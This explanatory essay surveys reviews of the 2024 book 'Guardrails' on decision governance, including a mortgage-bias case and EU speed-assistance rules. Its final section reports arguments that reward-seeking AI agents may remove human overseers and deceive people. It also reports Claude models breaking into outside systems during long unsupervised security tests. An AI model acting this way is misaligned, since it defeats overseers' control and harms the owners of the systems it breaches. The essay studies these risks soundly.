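# Reception and criticism of Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger's "Guardrails" (2024)

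## What "Guardrails" argues

*Guardrails: Guiding Human Decisions in the Age of AI* is a short book about how a society steers its members' choices and how much of that steering it should leave to software. Urs Gasser holds a chair at the Technical University of Munich, where he works on public policy and the governance of new technology, and directed Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society from 2009 to 2021. His co-author, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, is professor of internet governance and regulation at the University of Oxford and wrote *Delete*, a book in praise of forgetting in the digital age. Kirkus Reviews dates the hardcover to 5 March 2024, and Ingram Academic dates the paperback to 19 August 2025. The publisher, Princeton University Press, presents the book as a reply to those who would let technology take over wherever people decide badly.

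According to the table of contents in Open Library's *Guardrails* (2024), chapter 1 covers decisions and chapter 2 covers early attempts to govern the internet. Chapters 3 to 5 cover misinformation, bias and doubt. The book doesn't turn to what a good guardrail looks like until chapter 6, which is followed by self-restraint, case studies, machines and the future. The library abstract in the College of Europe's *Guardrails* follows the same order, describing the failures of quick technical fixes before the principles.

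### From governing data to governing decisions

In "Guardrails", a guardrail is any social or technical structure that guides a person's decision, such as a law, norm, habit, checklist or piece of software. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger borrow the word from the barriers along roads and the rails on boats, which keep people from going over the edge by accident but don't stop anyone who wants to climb over. The book is not about the safeguards that AI developers also call guardrails, which are rules and filters added to a model to make harmful or false output less likely.

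Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger treat a decision as a messy process in which a person gathers information, interprets it through mental models of how the world works, generates and compares options, and may go back for more information before choosing. Guardrails can act at any point in this process. In *Guardrails*, its notice of the book's launch at Harvard, the Berkman Klein Center distinguishes constraints on information, norms for choosing among options, and consequences that bind people to what they chose. Laws that require drug makers to disclose side effects act on information, as does the academic custom of declaring conflicts of interest. Consumer protection law can act after the choice by letting a buyer reverse it, an example Mayer-Schönberger gave in a talk that his host, Janus Boye, wrote up.

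"Guardrails" focuses on decisions because they are how people change the world, and it calls the capacity to make them human agency. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger leave aside whether this agency is real or only a by-product of biochemistry, since for their purposes it is enough that people experience themselves as choosing. Because one person's choice can alter many other lives (the book opens with a mid-air collision in 2002), guardrails are also a society's most direct means of influencing its own course.

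*Guardrails* then proposes a change in what regulators should look at. In the talk, Mayer-Schönberger told the history in stages. In the late 1990s the argument was about infrastructure, specifically who owned the routers and the important domain names. The book also includes an early episode from 1993, when a user of the online game LambdaMOO took over other players' characters and subjected them to a virtual rape. Fuxreiter (2024) recounts in *Book review* that people began to debate how anyone could regulate a space that crosses borders, but the game's administrators had already expelled the offender. The people who controlled the code were, in practice, making the law.

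Later, with social media and big data, attention moved to information and the companies that hold most of it. Mayer-Schönberger described the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, as almost entirely a law about data. He and Gasser think this focus is mistaken, or at least dangerously incomplete. They argue that AI is attractive because it promises better decisions, and that better access to insights matters only as a means to that end. The more people learn about their own cognitive flaws and what machine learning can do, the more tempted they are to hand decisions over. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger therefore use the term "decision governance" for shaping how decisions are made, as distinct from governing networks or data. They see AI as the newest in a long series of devices for guiding decisions, which includes social norms and laws.

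### The case against delegating to software

"Guardrails" begins by conceding that people decide badly. They often choose under time pressure, with incomplete, contradictory or one-sided information, and they cannot foresee what a measure will lead to. Cognitive biases that nobody can switch off at will distort their reasoning. Some choices are also irreversible, which is the subject of chapter 5. Help from a machine that can sift more data than any person, and that never tires, is therefore worth considering.

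*Guardrails* locates the difficulty in the kind of rule a machine can follow, drawing on the historian of science Lorraine Daston's distinction between thick and thin rules. Thick rules come with examples, exceptions and room for judgement, while thin rules are brief, leave out context, and can be run by a computer. In her short account of the idea, the Next Big Idea Club's *Rules*, Daston compares thin rules to the rules of chess. She adds that people learn to apply mathematical rules by working through many examples, a method teachers have relied on for thousands of years. Thin rules come without such support and work as long as the world stays predictable. In a crisis they tend to thicken, because exceptions pile up.

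Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger see a drift from thick rules to thin ones as more guidance moves into software. A smart contract, a program that executes an agreement automatically on a blockchain, replaces a human intermediary who might have asked what the parties meant. Whether people regard a decision as appropriate depends on prior knowledge, goals and context, which thin rules omit. One of their examples is the moderation of online speech. Berkey (2024), a physician who reviewed the book, reports their point that filtering algorithms handle social context and shifting norms poorly, so Facebook had to employ 15,000 human moderators as well.

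Machine learning does not escape this objection. A system that learns from millions of cases absorbs a good deal of context without anyone writing it down, but those cases lie in the past. If it learns from earlier decisions, it will recommend what people used to decide, including what they decided out of prejudice. Removing race or sex from the data does not fix this, because the discriminatory pattern persists in the remaining variables. Berkey reports the authors' phrase for this problem, "bias in, bias out." Humans are biased too, but they can at least understand what it would mean to overcome a bias, which the authors deny an algorithm can do.

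Once a system is in use, its decisions become part of the data from which its successors learn. As their share of the data grows, the original bias grows with each round, and cases at the margin, such as minorities and unusual circumstances, become less visible. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger object to the loss of variety as well as to the unfairness, because a society needs a range of options to cope with surprises, and a machine that reproduces the usual answer narrows that range. Fuxreiter summarises their position as saying that AI works well only for people who are content to keep things as they have always been, and that nobody can predict all the changes to come.

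"Guardrails" criticizes technological solutionism, the belief that every social problem has a technical fix, but it does not claim that technology is unfit to guide decisions. In the opening chapter, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger say that the principles behind a guardrail's design matter more than whether it is technical or social.

### The mortgage case and the figure of 80%

The best-documented example concerns Crystal Marie and Eskias McDaniels, a Black couple who wanted to buy a house in Charlotte, North Carolina, for $375,000. Each earned roughly six figures, and they had high credit scores and had saved more than the required down payment. In August 2019, two days before they were due to sign, the loan officer called to say that the deal would not close. Crystal Marie McDaniels thought that an algorithm was rejecting the application, according to WCCB Charlotte's *The Secret Bias Hidden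 In Mortgage-Approval Algorithms*, a local broadcaster's reprint of the story. According to the book's notes, the lender denied that race was a factor, and the couple eventually got the mortgage with help from an estate agent and her employer. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger tell the story in chapter 9, on machines, although it illustrates the mechanism described in a much earlier chapter on bias.

According to the story, lenders were 80% more likely to deny Black applicants than White applicants with similar finances. The 80% figure comes from an investigation by Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner for The Markup, an American news organisation (The Markup, *Investigations and Tools*). Martinez (2021) explains the method in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*. US lenders must report their mortgage applications to the federal government, and the public file for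 2019 held more than 17 million of them. Martinez kept only applications for conventional loans (those without government insurance) to buy a home the buyer would live in, and only those that ended in a loan or a denial. That left 2,433,071 applications.

A logistic regression, which relates many variables to a yes-or-no outcome, then compared applicants while holding 17 variables constant. These included income, loan amount and property value, as well as the ratio of debt to income and the share of the property's value that the buyer was financing, two measures that lenders had complained were missing from such analyses. The multiples for denial, relative to White applicants, were as follows:

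| Applicants | Denial, relative to White applicants |
|---|---|
| Black | 1.8 |
| Native American | 1.7 |
| Asian/Pacific Islander | 1.5 |
| Latino | 1.4 |

The 80% figure comes from the 1.8 in the top row. Logistic regression produces odds ratios, which are somewhat larger here than ratios of probability. For example, if a lender denied 10 of every 100 White applicants, odds 1.8 times as high would mean about 17 denials for every 100 comparable Black applicants. That is still a large gap, an increase of roughly two thirds.

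Lenders had a more serious complaint. Martinez could not control for credit scores because the public file omits them for privacy, and the American Bankers Association replied that credit scores and histories can explain why seemingly similar applicants fare differently. The Mortgage Bankers Association also objected to the exclusion of government-insured loans, which exist partly for borrowers with lower scores. Martinez answers the first objection by citing the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has access to the scores and found higher denial rates for people of color even after controlling for credit scores.

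The file also omits the automated underwriting system's recommendation, which a lender may override. The 1.8 figure therefore describes lenders' decisions, whether made by software, staff or both. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger explain the figure by saying that a machine learned the disparity from past decisions, but the regression did not test that explanation.

### Three principles for good guardrails

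Chapter 6 opens with a story showing that social guardrails can be as bad as technical ones, so trusting custom and institutions over software is not a sufficient remedy. Robert Falcon Scott, a British naval officer, led the Terra Nova expedition towards the South Pole, reached it about a month after the Norwegian Roald Amundsen, and died with his companions on the way back. Amundsen returned without incident. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger argue that social guardrails shaped the decisions that killed Scott's party. They therefore need a standard for judging both social and technical guardrails. They reject consistency and coherence as the key design principles and adopt three others, which Boye lists in a summary of the chapter.

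"Guardrails" argues that good guardrails empower the individual. They should help people become better at deciding, and neither a machine nor the collective should second-guess what is good for them. Mayer-Schönberger holds that a person should always be able to decide against the guidance. His counterexample in the talk was a chip that physically keeps a car below the speed limit. The chip takes away the choice drivers have under a posted limit, which is to speed and risk a penalty.

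Guardrails should also be socially anchored. They grow out of public discussion, particularly in democracies, and people apply and enforce them in a social setting, so a rule without roots in that setting will not last long. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger use the founding of ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the internet's domain names, as their example. It shows how formal guardrails, such as an organisation's legal rules, depend on informal ones, such as shared expectations about behaviour. When the two are connected, they reinforce each other and are more durable than either would be alone. The two authors rely for the history on Milton Mueller's *Ruling the Root* and on the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who discussed it with one of them in 2002.

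The remaining principle is that guardrails should encourage learning, both by the person who decides and by everyone who might benefit from the result. This requires transparency, Mayer-Schönberger argued in the talk, because nobody can learn from a hidden mistake. It also requires guardrails that people can change. "Guardrails" takes as its model the Rule of St Benedict, the sixth-century code for monastic life, which is thick in Daston's sense: it is long, covers many particular cases, and leaves much to discretion. Benedict even invited readers whom a provision did not suit to propose a better one, and "Guardrails" credits this flexibility with helping the Rule adapt as times changed. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger concede that constant readjustment takes effort, but they think it is worthwhile in the long run.

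### Self-restraint

But thick rules, as Daston also observed, can grow so elaborate that everyone finds an exception to invoke and nobody can see what the rule requires. A guardrail can take in too little context to fit the case at hand, or so much that it becomes useless. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger call this a governance trap and devote chapter 7 to it. The works they cite there include a quantitative study of the growth of legislation and a report by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, on how YouTube's automatic copyright filter discourages lawful uses of protected material.

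Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger offer no formula for the right amount of context, but they ask those who set guardrails to exercise self-restraint. The launch notice mentions four design principles and the chapter title lists three, so self-restraint is presumably the fourth. The principle covers a wide range of conduct. One of the chapter's sources is about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm and so kept a dangerous situation from escalating. Others are about the US Supreme Court and the doctrine that judges should use their power sparingly. Law appeals to Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger because courts keep renegotiating how a general rule applies to each case. Fuxreiter thinks the demand for self-restraint also covers technology, meaning that technical tools may be useful but should not replace social institutions such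 as law.

Chapter 8 looks at guardrails that people have already built, including the emergency teams that coordinate responses to cyberattacks, the arrangements Ghana and Burkina Faso use to share the water of the Volta, and the procedures Wikipedia's editors use to settle disputes. Chapter 9 returns to machines and compares the mortgage case with Creative Commons, whose standard licences let authors permit others to reuse their work. Since 2002 these licences have had a machine-readable form, so software can find and sort the works they cover, while the author still decides whether to share a work and on what terms.

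## Is the broad framing a strength, or too general to apply?

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger treat laws, habits, checklists and software as one category and judge them all by the same few principles. Most reviewers liked that range. Three of them also noted that it leaves readers without specific instructions, though only one, writing in a German newspaper, considered this a flaw in the argument itself.

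### The case for breadth

Joanna Bryson, of the Hertie School in Berlin, made the strongest claim for the book's breadth. Her one-page review in *Science*, *Governing society with flexible AI* (Bryson, 2024), appeared within two weeks of the book's publication. In the passage that Princeton University Press reprints, she says she had never before met "so much clarity about the full context of governance", or about how its parts relate to AI. She admires the book there for showing the whole system that steers people, where a specialist would describe one part of it.

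In a blog post about the review, Bryson goes further and concludes from the book's three principles that it is "a very bad thing" when corporations, and sometimes governments, encode limits in a form that is both digital and inflexible. This is the best evidence that the principles have content, because they count against any limit that nobody can adjust, whether in a car or a payment system.

Manuela Lenzen, who reviewed the book for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, was more specific about what the broad category adds. She credits Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger with drawing attention to an important and often overlooked level between individual decision-making, which is well studied, and explicit rules and laws. Her examples include habits, role expectations, the tricks that management seminars teach, and emergency checklists. A checklist determines what a person under pressure looks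 at first, though it need not be a law and isn't a fact about anyone's psychology. The book's definition also covers statutes, so her praise is for one part of the category.

Franklin Berkey, a family physician at Penn State, applied the argument to medicine, which the book covers only lightly. He begins with decision fatigue. Surgeons schedule fewer patients for operations near the end of a shift, and office-based physicians order fewer tests as the day goes on. Doctors therefore have the problem the book describes, of tired people making consequential choices, and the same temptation to let a machine take over. Berkey finds the chapters on misinformation and bias easy to apply to medicine, and he tells family physicians that their jobs are secure. The argument therefore applies beyond the book's main subjects, but Berkey doesn't propose a guardrail for the surgeon at the end of the shift,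 and it is hard to see how anyone could use the principles alone to choose between a checklist, a cap on hours and a prompt on a screen.

Other favourable reviews address the broad framing more briefly. Elizabeth DeNoma (2024), a literary editor in Seattle who wrote for the book-trade newsletter *Shelf Awareness*, called the book "critical guidance" for life in this century. She enjoyed the range of its stories, which run from housing discrimination to polar exploration. One is about Joe Cassidy, a double agent whose false information may have spurred the Soviet Union to real gains in chemical warfare. She concludes from the argument that understanding context and change is a distinctly human ability, which people should protect and not hand over completely to technology. Soma Fuxreiter found the book "very useful and instructive" and linked its guardrails to the "social practices" of the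 sociologist Anthony Giddens, structures that reshape the society that produces them. Jeffrey Mazo reviewed it for *Survival*, a journal of international politics and strategy. The bookseller Schweitzer quotes one sentence from his review, which calls the book "meticulously researched, insightful and cleanly argued" but does not show what he thought of its range.

The publisher also prints five endorsements, which carry less weight than a review commissioned by an editor because the publisher chose them to sell the book. Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study contrasts the "variety and agility" of societal guardrails with brittle technology, and Mark Lemley of Stanford calls the book "delightfully wide-ranging". The other three address the book's usefulness. Darren Walker, then president of the Ford Foundation, sees a "much-needed strategy", the legal writer Richard Susskind finds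 the book "erudite yet practical", and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the International Telecommunication Union, welcomes a contribution to both the theory and the practice of governance. The dispute is over whether the book is practical, and none of these three names a practice that it would change.

### Where the guidance runs out

The earliest doubt appeared almost five months before the hardcover, in a *Kirkus Reviews* notice from 15 October 2023 listed by the bookseller Book & Mortar. Kirkus warns that readers expecting a "one-size-fits-all model of regulation" will be disappointed, and describes a conceptual framework that sets clear boundaries but leaves room for innovation and changing circumstances. The warning is about readers' expectations more than the book's merit. Kirkus even treats the shortcomings of existing schemes, including the EU's attempts to regulate technology, as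 lessons in how to balance competing concerns.

Kirkus is blunter about the prose, calling the book dense, complex and written for academics. Bryson, in the publisher's excerpt, calls it short and readable. The two judgements are compatible because Bryson is an academic who has worked on AI for a long time, while Kirkus advises booksellers, librarians and general readers. Berkey takes a position in between, describing the book as a broad overview of a dense academic topic that the stories make accessible.

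Berkey also says that *Guardrails* does not provide "the ultimate answer". He expects the solutions to be more societal than technical and to rest on human oversight, within a flexible framework that seeks compromise. Fuxreiter, by contrast, reports that the second half of the book develops effective technical solutions to the problems set out in the first. Berkey's reading fits Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger's own account better, since the Berkman Klein Center's launch notice describes the innovation they want as less technical than social. Still, the book's remedy can't be very specific if two sympathetic readers disagree about what kind of remedy it is.

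Lenzen puts the objection most directly, writing that how people are to implement the flexible guardrails Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger call for remains "a little abstract". Her reason is that they prefer thick rules, and Daston has warned that the exceptions to such a rule can pile up until nobody can follow it. Lenzen notes that they respond to this difficulty by appealing to the virtue of restraint. Restraint is an attitude rule-makers can adopt, but it gives them no way to judge when a rule has too many exceptions.

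The book's opening story strengthens the objection, although no reviewer uses it this way. As Berkey retells it, airline crews over Germany in 2002 received contradictory instructions from an air traffic controller and an automatic collision warning system, and the decision to follow the controller proved fatal. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger still maintain that blindly accepting a machine's decision is deeply flawed, and one accident doesn't refute them. But the crew used the freedom to go against the machine. The pilots lacked a clear rule about which of the two guardrails took precedence, and a principle that a person must always be able to decide otherwise doesn't supply one.

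The book's own principles offer a good reply to Lenzen. If guardrails must grow out of public discussion in a particular society, and people must be able to revise them, then a finished model that two professors designed for every country would violate those principles. *Governing AI With Intelligence* (Gasser, 2024) also supports this reply, finding that AI ethics initiatives share areas of concern but differ considerably across geographies and cultures. On this view, the book's generality follows from its theory, and local institutions have to work out the details.

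Lenzen seems to partly accept this, as she ends her review with St Benedict's invitation to propose other rules. But the comparison also counts against the book, because Benedict's invitation was part of a code that already governed many particular situations, which gave his monks specific rules to amend. *Guardrails* offers the invitation, principles and a set of case studies, but no draft set of rules.

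### What Mayer-Schönberger adds

The remarks below make two of the principles more specific. They come from the 2024 talk that Janus Boye summarised, and neither author wrote them as a reply to these reviews.

Mayer-Schönberger drew on examples from Spotify and from science, and treated transparency as a precondition of learning and of some of the other design principles. Whoever sets a guardrail must therefore keep a record of how it performs and let others see it, which a regulator can check. A guardrail without such a record fails that check even if its guidance is wise.

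The other concerns the right to go against guidance. Mayer-Schönberger prefers guardrails less intrusive than a chip that limits a car's speed. He warned that people who stop questioning a machine turn into automatons who press its button, and he cited a Korean airliner that crashed on automatic landing because, in his account, its pilots had unlearned how to decide to land by hand. People can therefore lose an option they don't use, even if nobody prohibits it. This standard is more demanding than a formal override, because people must also keep the skill and habit of using one.

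In the same talk, he mentioned anti-lock brakes as another case of a machine's decision set against a human one. The example shows how much the principle depends on what "intrusive" means. The system releases and reapplies the brakes faster than a driver could, and few drivers feel that it has taken a choice away from them. A plausible distinction is that anti-lock brakes carry out the driver's decision to stop, whereas the chip overrides the driver's decision. This distinction is useful, but readers have to add it to the stated principle themselves.

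Mayer-Schönberger has also discussed application elsewhere. DataCamp's *Guardrails for the Future of AI with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger* (2024), the description of a 50-minute podcast episode, lists the design of guardrails and their use in business among its topics but doesn't give his answers. For the 2024 launch events, New York University announced Julia Stoyanovich, who directs its Center for Responsible AI, as respondent to Gasser's talk on 8 March, and the Berkman Klein Center announced a conversation with Lis Sylvan and the security expert Bruce Schneier. Both notices were published before the events and attribute no opinion of the book to these guests, so they can't be cited as evidence of support or criticism.

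### A test: speed assistance in European cars

Mayer-Schönberger's chip closely resembles intelligent speed assistance, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) makes compulsory in new motor vehicles. The regulation defines this as a system that helps the driver keep to an appropriate speed "by providing dedicated and appropriate feedback". The requirement took effect for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new cars in 2024. The system determines the speed limit from road signs, signals from roadside infrastructure or electronic maps, and alerts the driver when the car exceeds it.

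Article 6(2) then restricts what the device may do. The driver must be able to switch it off, although it comes back on each time someone starts the vehicle. It must not affect the driver's ability to exceed the speed that it prompts. Other devices in the same regulation leave the driver more or less freedom:

| Device | Can the driver switch it off? | Can the driver override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent speed assistance | Yes, until the next start | Yes |
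| Emergency braking and lane-keeping | Yes, one system at a time, by a sequence of actions, until the next start | Yes |
| Event data recorder | No | Does not steer the car |
| Mayer-Schönberger's speed chip (not in the regulation) | No | No |

The principle of empowerment rules out the bottom row, and European legislators reached the same result. The override also has a practical use, because a posted limit makes little allowance for exceptions and the software can misread a sign or work from an old map. The regulation calls for performance targets that avoid or minimise errors in real driving, which implies that some will occur.

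Above that line the principle gives much less guidance. Carmakers may choose among four kinds of feedback: a visual signal followed by a warning sound, a visual signal followed by a vibration, pressure from the accelerator pedal, and automatic control of the car's speed. All four let the driver make the final decision. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, argues in *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* (2021) that they differ greatly. It favours systems that cut engine power at the speed limit until the driver pushes the pedal further down, and estimates that these could reduce road deaths by 20%. The simplest permitted version only makes a sound, for at most five seconds. ETSC expects it to be much less effective, because drivers find such warnings annoying and are more likely to turn them off.

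Mayer-Schönberger's preference for the less intrusive option favours the sound, while ETSC's estimate favours the pedal. The estimate is a campaigner's forecast and predates the mandate, but if it is roughly right, somebody has to weigh a slight resistance under the driver's foot against a fifth of road deaths, some of them pedestrians who had no say in how fast the car was going. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger know that one person's choice can affect other people's lives, and they see this as a reason to have guardrails at all. However, their first principle describes what a guardrail must do for the person deciding, and it gives no way to weigh that person's freedom against other people's safety.

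Social anchoring requires guardrails to grow out of public discussion, so it would rule out a speed limiter that a manufacturer installed on its own authority. The speed-assistance rules easily meet this requirement, because the European Parliament and Council adopted the regulation and the European Commission consulted on the technical details. Participants complained that the sound could annoy drivers and that systems would struggle with signs that only imply a limit. The Commission says it met these concerns as far as possible and had general support from member states and stakeholders.

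ETSC gives a different account, attributing the sound-only option to "strong and sustained industry pressure". That pressure could be seen as part of public discussion, or as a sign that one group of participants had more weight than the others. The principle requires roots in society but does not specify how much weight each group should have. It also does not settle what to do about drivers who dislike the result. If millions of them switch the system off at every start, one could conclude that the rule has failed to take root, or that it needs a form that is harder to ignore.

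The rules do surprisingly well on learning. The European Union (2021) requires data on how drivers use the system, including the average time between switching it on and off, with separate figures for each kind of feedback. National approval authorities had to pass the combined data to the Commission in July 2024 and at least every six months for the next two years. ETSC welcomed this as a chance to see which systems work best and to improve them. The arrangement is close to what Mayer-Schönberger asks for, a guardrail whose performance is monitored by a public body.

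The time to switch-off measures only what drivers tolerate, and a feeble warning might do well because it is easy to ignore. To learn which version saves lives, the Commission would have to link the type of feedback to crashes. The event data recorder, which captures speed and braking around a collision, could help with that. It is also the only one of the regulation's devices in the table that the driver cannot turn off, so the law puts learning ahead of individual choice in this case. It protects the individual by requiring that the data be anonymous and that authorities use them only for accident research and analysis. A reader of *Guardrails* could defend this arrangement as self-restraint by the rule-maker or reject it in the name of empowerment, and the book does not rank the two.

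This choice may soon come up again. In the Slovak business daily article *Pípanie bola len predohra*, Petrík (2026) reports that the Commission is considering a new generation of speed assistant that could reduce engine power. *L'Europe cherche à freiner automatiquement votre voiture* (2026), from the French motoring site Caradisiac, describes a possible law under which cars would slow themselves by 2030, and calls the idea particularly dangerous. Hughes (2026), in *EU Wants To Slow Down Fast Drivers Using Satellites In Orbit*, gives the same year for limits that rely on GPS. These are press reports about a plan, and the most important detail for *Guardrails* is whether drivers could still override the limit. If they could not, the device would be Mayer-Schönberger's chip, and legislators would first have to change Article 6(2). If they could, the EU would be requiring something that carmakers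 may already install, and the principles would give the Commission little help in deciding whether to do so.

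## Does the book neglect the distinct risks of advanced AI?

Whether *Guardrails* neglects the dangers of advanced AI depends partly on whether AI is its subject, and reviewers disagreed about that. Kirkus introduced Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger as specialists looking ahead "at the evolution of AI and how to control it" and described the book as a scholarly framework for regulating the technology. A reader who trusts that description would expect the book to cover the most severe risks, but Kirkus mentions only opaque systems, biased mortgage decisions and the duty of designers to explain what their algorithms do. DeNoma thought the book was about people, and asked how citizens can decide safely amid so much misinformation and what happens when AI replaces their choices.

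When *Science* approached Bryson in late 2023, she assumed that the book would deal at least partly with the model safeguards that developers were then adding to chatbots such as ChatGPT. She reports that these are not its topic. She explained the difference in two paragraphs that the journal cut for length and she put on her blog. A large language model, she writes, is at heart a prediction machine. Where it has too little information to predict from, its output is random, but the random parts read as convincingly as the accurate ones because its training data contain so much confident, fluent prose. It may also repeat objectionable or biased material that appears often enough in the data. Model safeguards add context to nudge the machine towards acceptable output, but they can't guarantee success.

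Because that guarantee is missing, Bryson considers model safeguards "akin" to the book's guardrails, which people can climb over or even move. The likeness is weaker than it looks, because a driver who breaks a posted speed limit is using the freedom that Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger want to protect. If a model produces what its safeguard should have prevented, the developer has a defect to fix, and nobody has gained a freedom worth protecting, except perhaps a user who tricked the model on purpose.

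None of these reviewers complains that the book underweights catastrophic risk or the possibility of people losing control of AI systems. A web search that included LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, also found no review that makes this criticism. Its absence is weak evidence about whether the book neglects these risks, since people who worry about them may not have read a book about human decisions.

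The book came up once when the speed of frontier AI development was in the news. John Palfrey recommended it in *Holding up more voices in this big week* (Palfrey, 2026) on 13 September 2026, the day after leaders of three of the biggest AI firms seemed to agree that development should slow down. Palfrey heads the MacArthur Foundation and once wrote a book with Gasser, so he is not neutral. He wanted the public to hear from more people than the heads of AI companies, and he wrote that *Guardrails* has lots of ideas about what might be done, but he named none of them. He endorsed outside verification of how firms align their models, limits on technical development, and international cooperation so that no country gains a lasting edge by racing ahead. These are mostly limits on what developers may build, which the book's principles address only indirectly.

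### An objection that no reviewer made

The best case against the book on this point has to come from work on other subjects. A month after *Guardrails* appeared, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt et al., 2024), published in *Science*, set out why some AI systems might escape human control. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers.

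Cohen and colleagues start with a system whose objective is to maximise a reward and which plans over long periods far more effectively than people do. The people in charge may at some point withhold the reward, perhaps because they dislike what the system is doing. A system that can foresee this has a strong incentive to take them out of the loop if it gets the opportunity. It doesn't need to be hostile or conscious, because removing them is a good way to keep the reward coming. They extend the argument from systems trained on rewards to long-term planning agents in general.

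They also think that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. A test can't show what a system would do with a real chance to escape control unless it gives the system that chance, which makes the test itself unsafe. They propose that regulators forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and tightly control the resources needed to build them.

A guardrail in the book's sense guides a person's decision, so it needs a person who is deciding while the guidance can still make a difference. An AI agent on a long task may take hundreds of steps between human decisions, and no law, custom or checklist written for people acts on those steps directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours without a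 human turn.

The book's principles fit such an agent badly. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger value the ability to go against guidance, which is what Cohen and colleagues fear in a machine. Learning, another of the book's principles, requires that someone can see a mistake and can still correct it, and a system with an incentive to deceive people threatens both conditions. The worry extends to real systems. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the frontier systems of that time as increasingly capable generalist agents that were rapidly developing skills in deception, persuasion and long-term planning.

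A second version of the objection comes from law and public policy. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that policymakers have fallen into an "analogy trap" by treating AI as a familiar category such as product, platform or infrastructure. They say some AI systems now function as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because these systems screen job applicants, determine loan approvals and execute trades with very little human involvement. They leave open whether such systems are conscious or have any moral status. Legal doctrines still presuppose a human decision-maker. For instance, a public agency's duty to give reasons remains tied to human officials even where the agency relies on AI to interpret and carry out its policy.

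Mayer-Schönberger's view that AI is the latest in a long line of devices for guiding decisions looks like another of these analogies. It groups AI with norms and laws, which don't act. However, *Guardrails* handles several of the examples in *The Digital Gorilla* well. When a bank lets software decide on mortgages, people have chosen to delegate, and *Guardrails* is largely about whether they should.

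Bryson would probably resist the idea of AI as an actor. *How and Why Maintain Human Agency and Digital Sovereignty*, Max Planck Law's notice of a talk she was due to give on 25 September 2026, reports her argument that AI systems "express capital and existing human culture, not personality". The notice doesn't mention the book. But if she is right, calling a system an actor draws attention away from the company that built and deployed it, and rules should keep addressing people.

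The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose does address people. A law against building certain agents guides developers' choices, so it is a guardrail in the book's own sense, applied at the last point where a human decision is sure to count. The book's concept of a guardrail can therefore cover the danger, but the remedy is harder to reconcile with its principles. A ban backed by fines resembles a posted speed limit, while strict control over the computing power developers need resembles the speed chip that Mayer-Schönberger objected to, because it is meant to take the option away. If a single developer's wrong choice could be catastrophic for everyone, it is hard to see why that developer should keep the option of making it.

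### How Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger answer

Neither author has replied to this objection, since nobody has put it to them in print. In the 2024 talk, as Boye summarises it, Mayer-Schönberger called it short-sighted to look at AI only through misinformation, bias or privacy, because he saw a bigger problem, that people become mere button-pressers. This is also a loss of control, but a gradual one, in which people give up deciding and the machine needs no aims of its own. Cohen and colleagues instead describe a machine that pushes people aside. Someone could believe in both dangers, and the first would make the second worse, because people who have stopped checking are easy to bypass.

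Advance notices of his other appearances add little. Keen On America's *Episode 1862*, an interview from before the book came out, was described as covering the need to regulate "big data companies like OpenAI". The programme's wording treats OpenAI as a holder of data, a focus the book argues regulators should leave behind. George Washington University's *Discussion of the new book "Guardrails"* (2024) announced a 2 May webinar with audience questions, and its summary of the book's argument doesn't mention agents or catastrophe.

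Gasser took up AI more directly in a chapter for *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science*, a collection edited by Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza (2025). There he uses "guardrails" for rules aimed at AI technology itself, as most people in the field do. He defines AI governance as the sum of all coexisting forms of collective regulation of machine-based systems whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", which is broad enough to cover an agent that acts on its own. He argues that this governance has many centres of decision with overlapping responsibilities, and no single body with ultimate authority. He also places it within a wider context of laws, cultural values and attitudes, much as *Guardrails* does with decisions. But the chapter describes the field and deliberately makes no policy recommendations. It also doesn't try to solve the problem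 that, with many centres, a ban on dangerous agents works only if every important one adopts it.

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger's fullest recent joint statement is *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, an essay published in The Regulatory Review in February 2026. It responds to the European Commission's plan to revise the AI Act before all of it had come into force. They were uneasy that both supporters and opponents of the revision seemed so certain. They suggest that AI regulators may be worrying about the wrong thing, like the authorities in the early days of steam trains who feared that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers.

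Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger argue that lawmakers should regulate AI now and revise the rules later, with "humility and learning". They write that waiting is itself a decision and resembles letting pollution run its course before anyone starts to clean up. They also reject the assumption that society has only one shot at regulating AI, because people make regulations and can change them. Regulators would gather evidence throughout the life of a rule and also improve their own methods of learning. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger admit that this is difficult in practice, because consensus is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability to revision.

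Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger attribute the advice to "our recent book", presumably *Guardrails*. If so, they present it, much as Kirkus did, as a book with something to say about regulating AI. That makes it harder to defend the omission of advanced AI's distinct risks by replying that advanced AI was never the book's subject.

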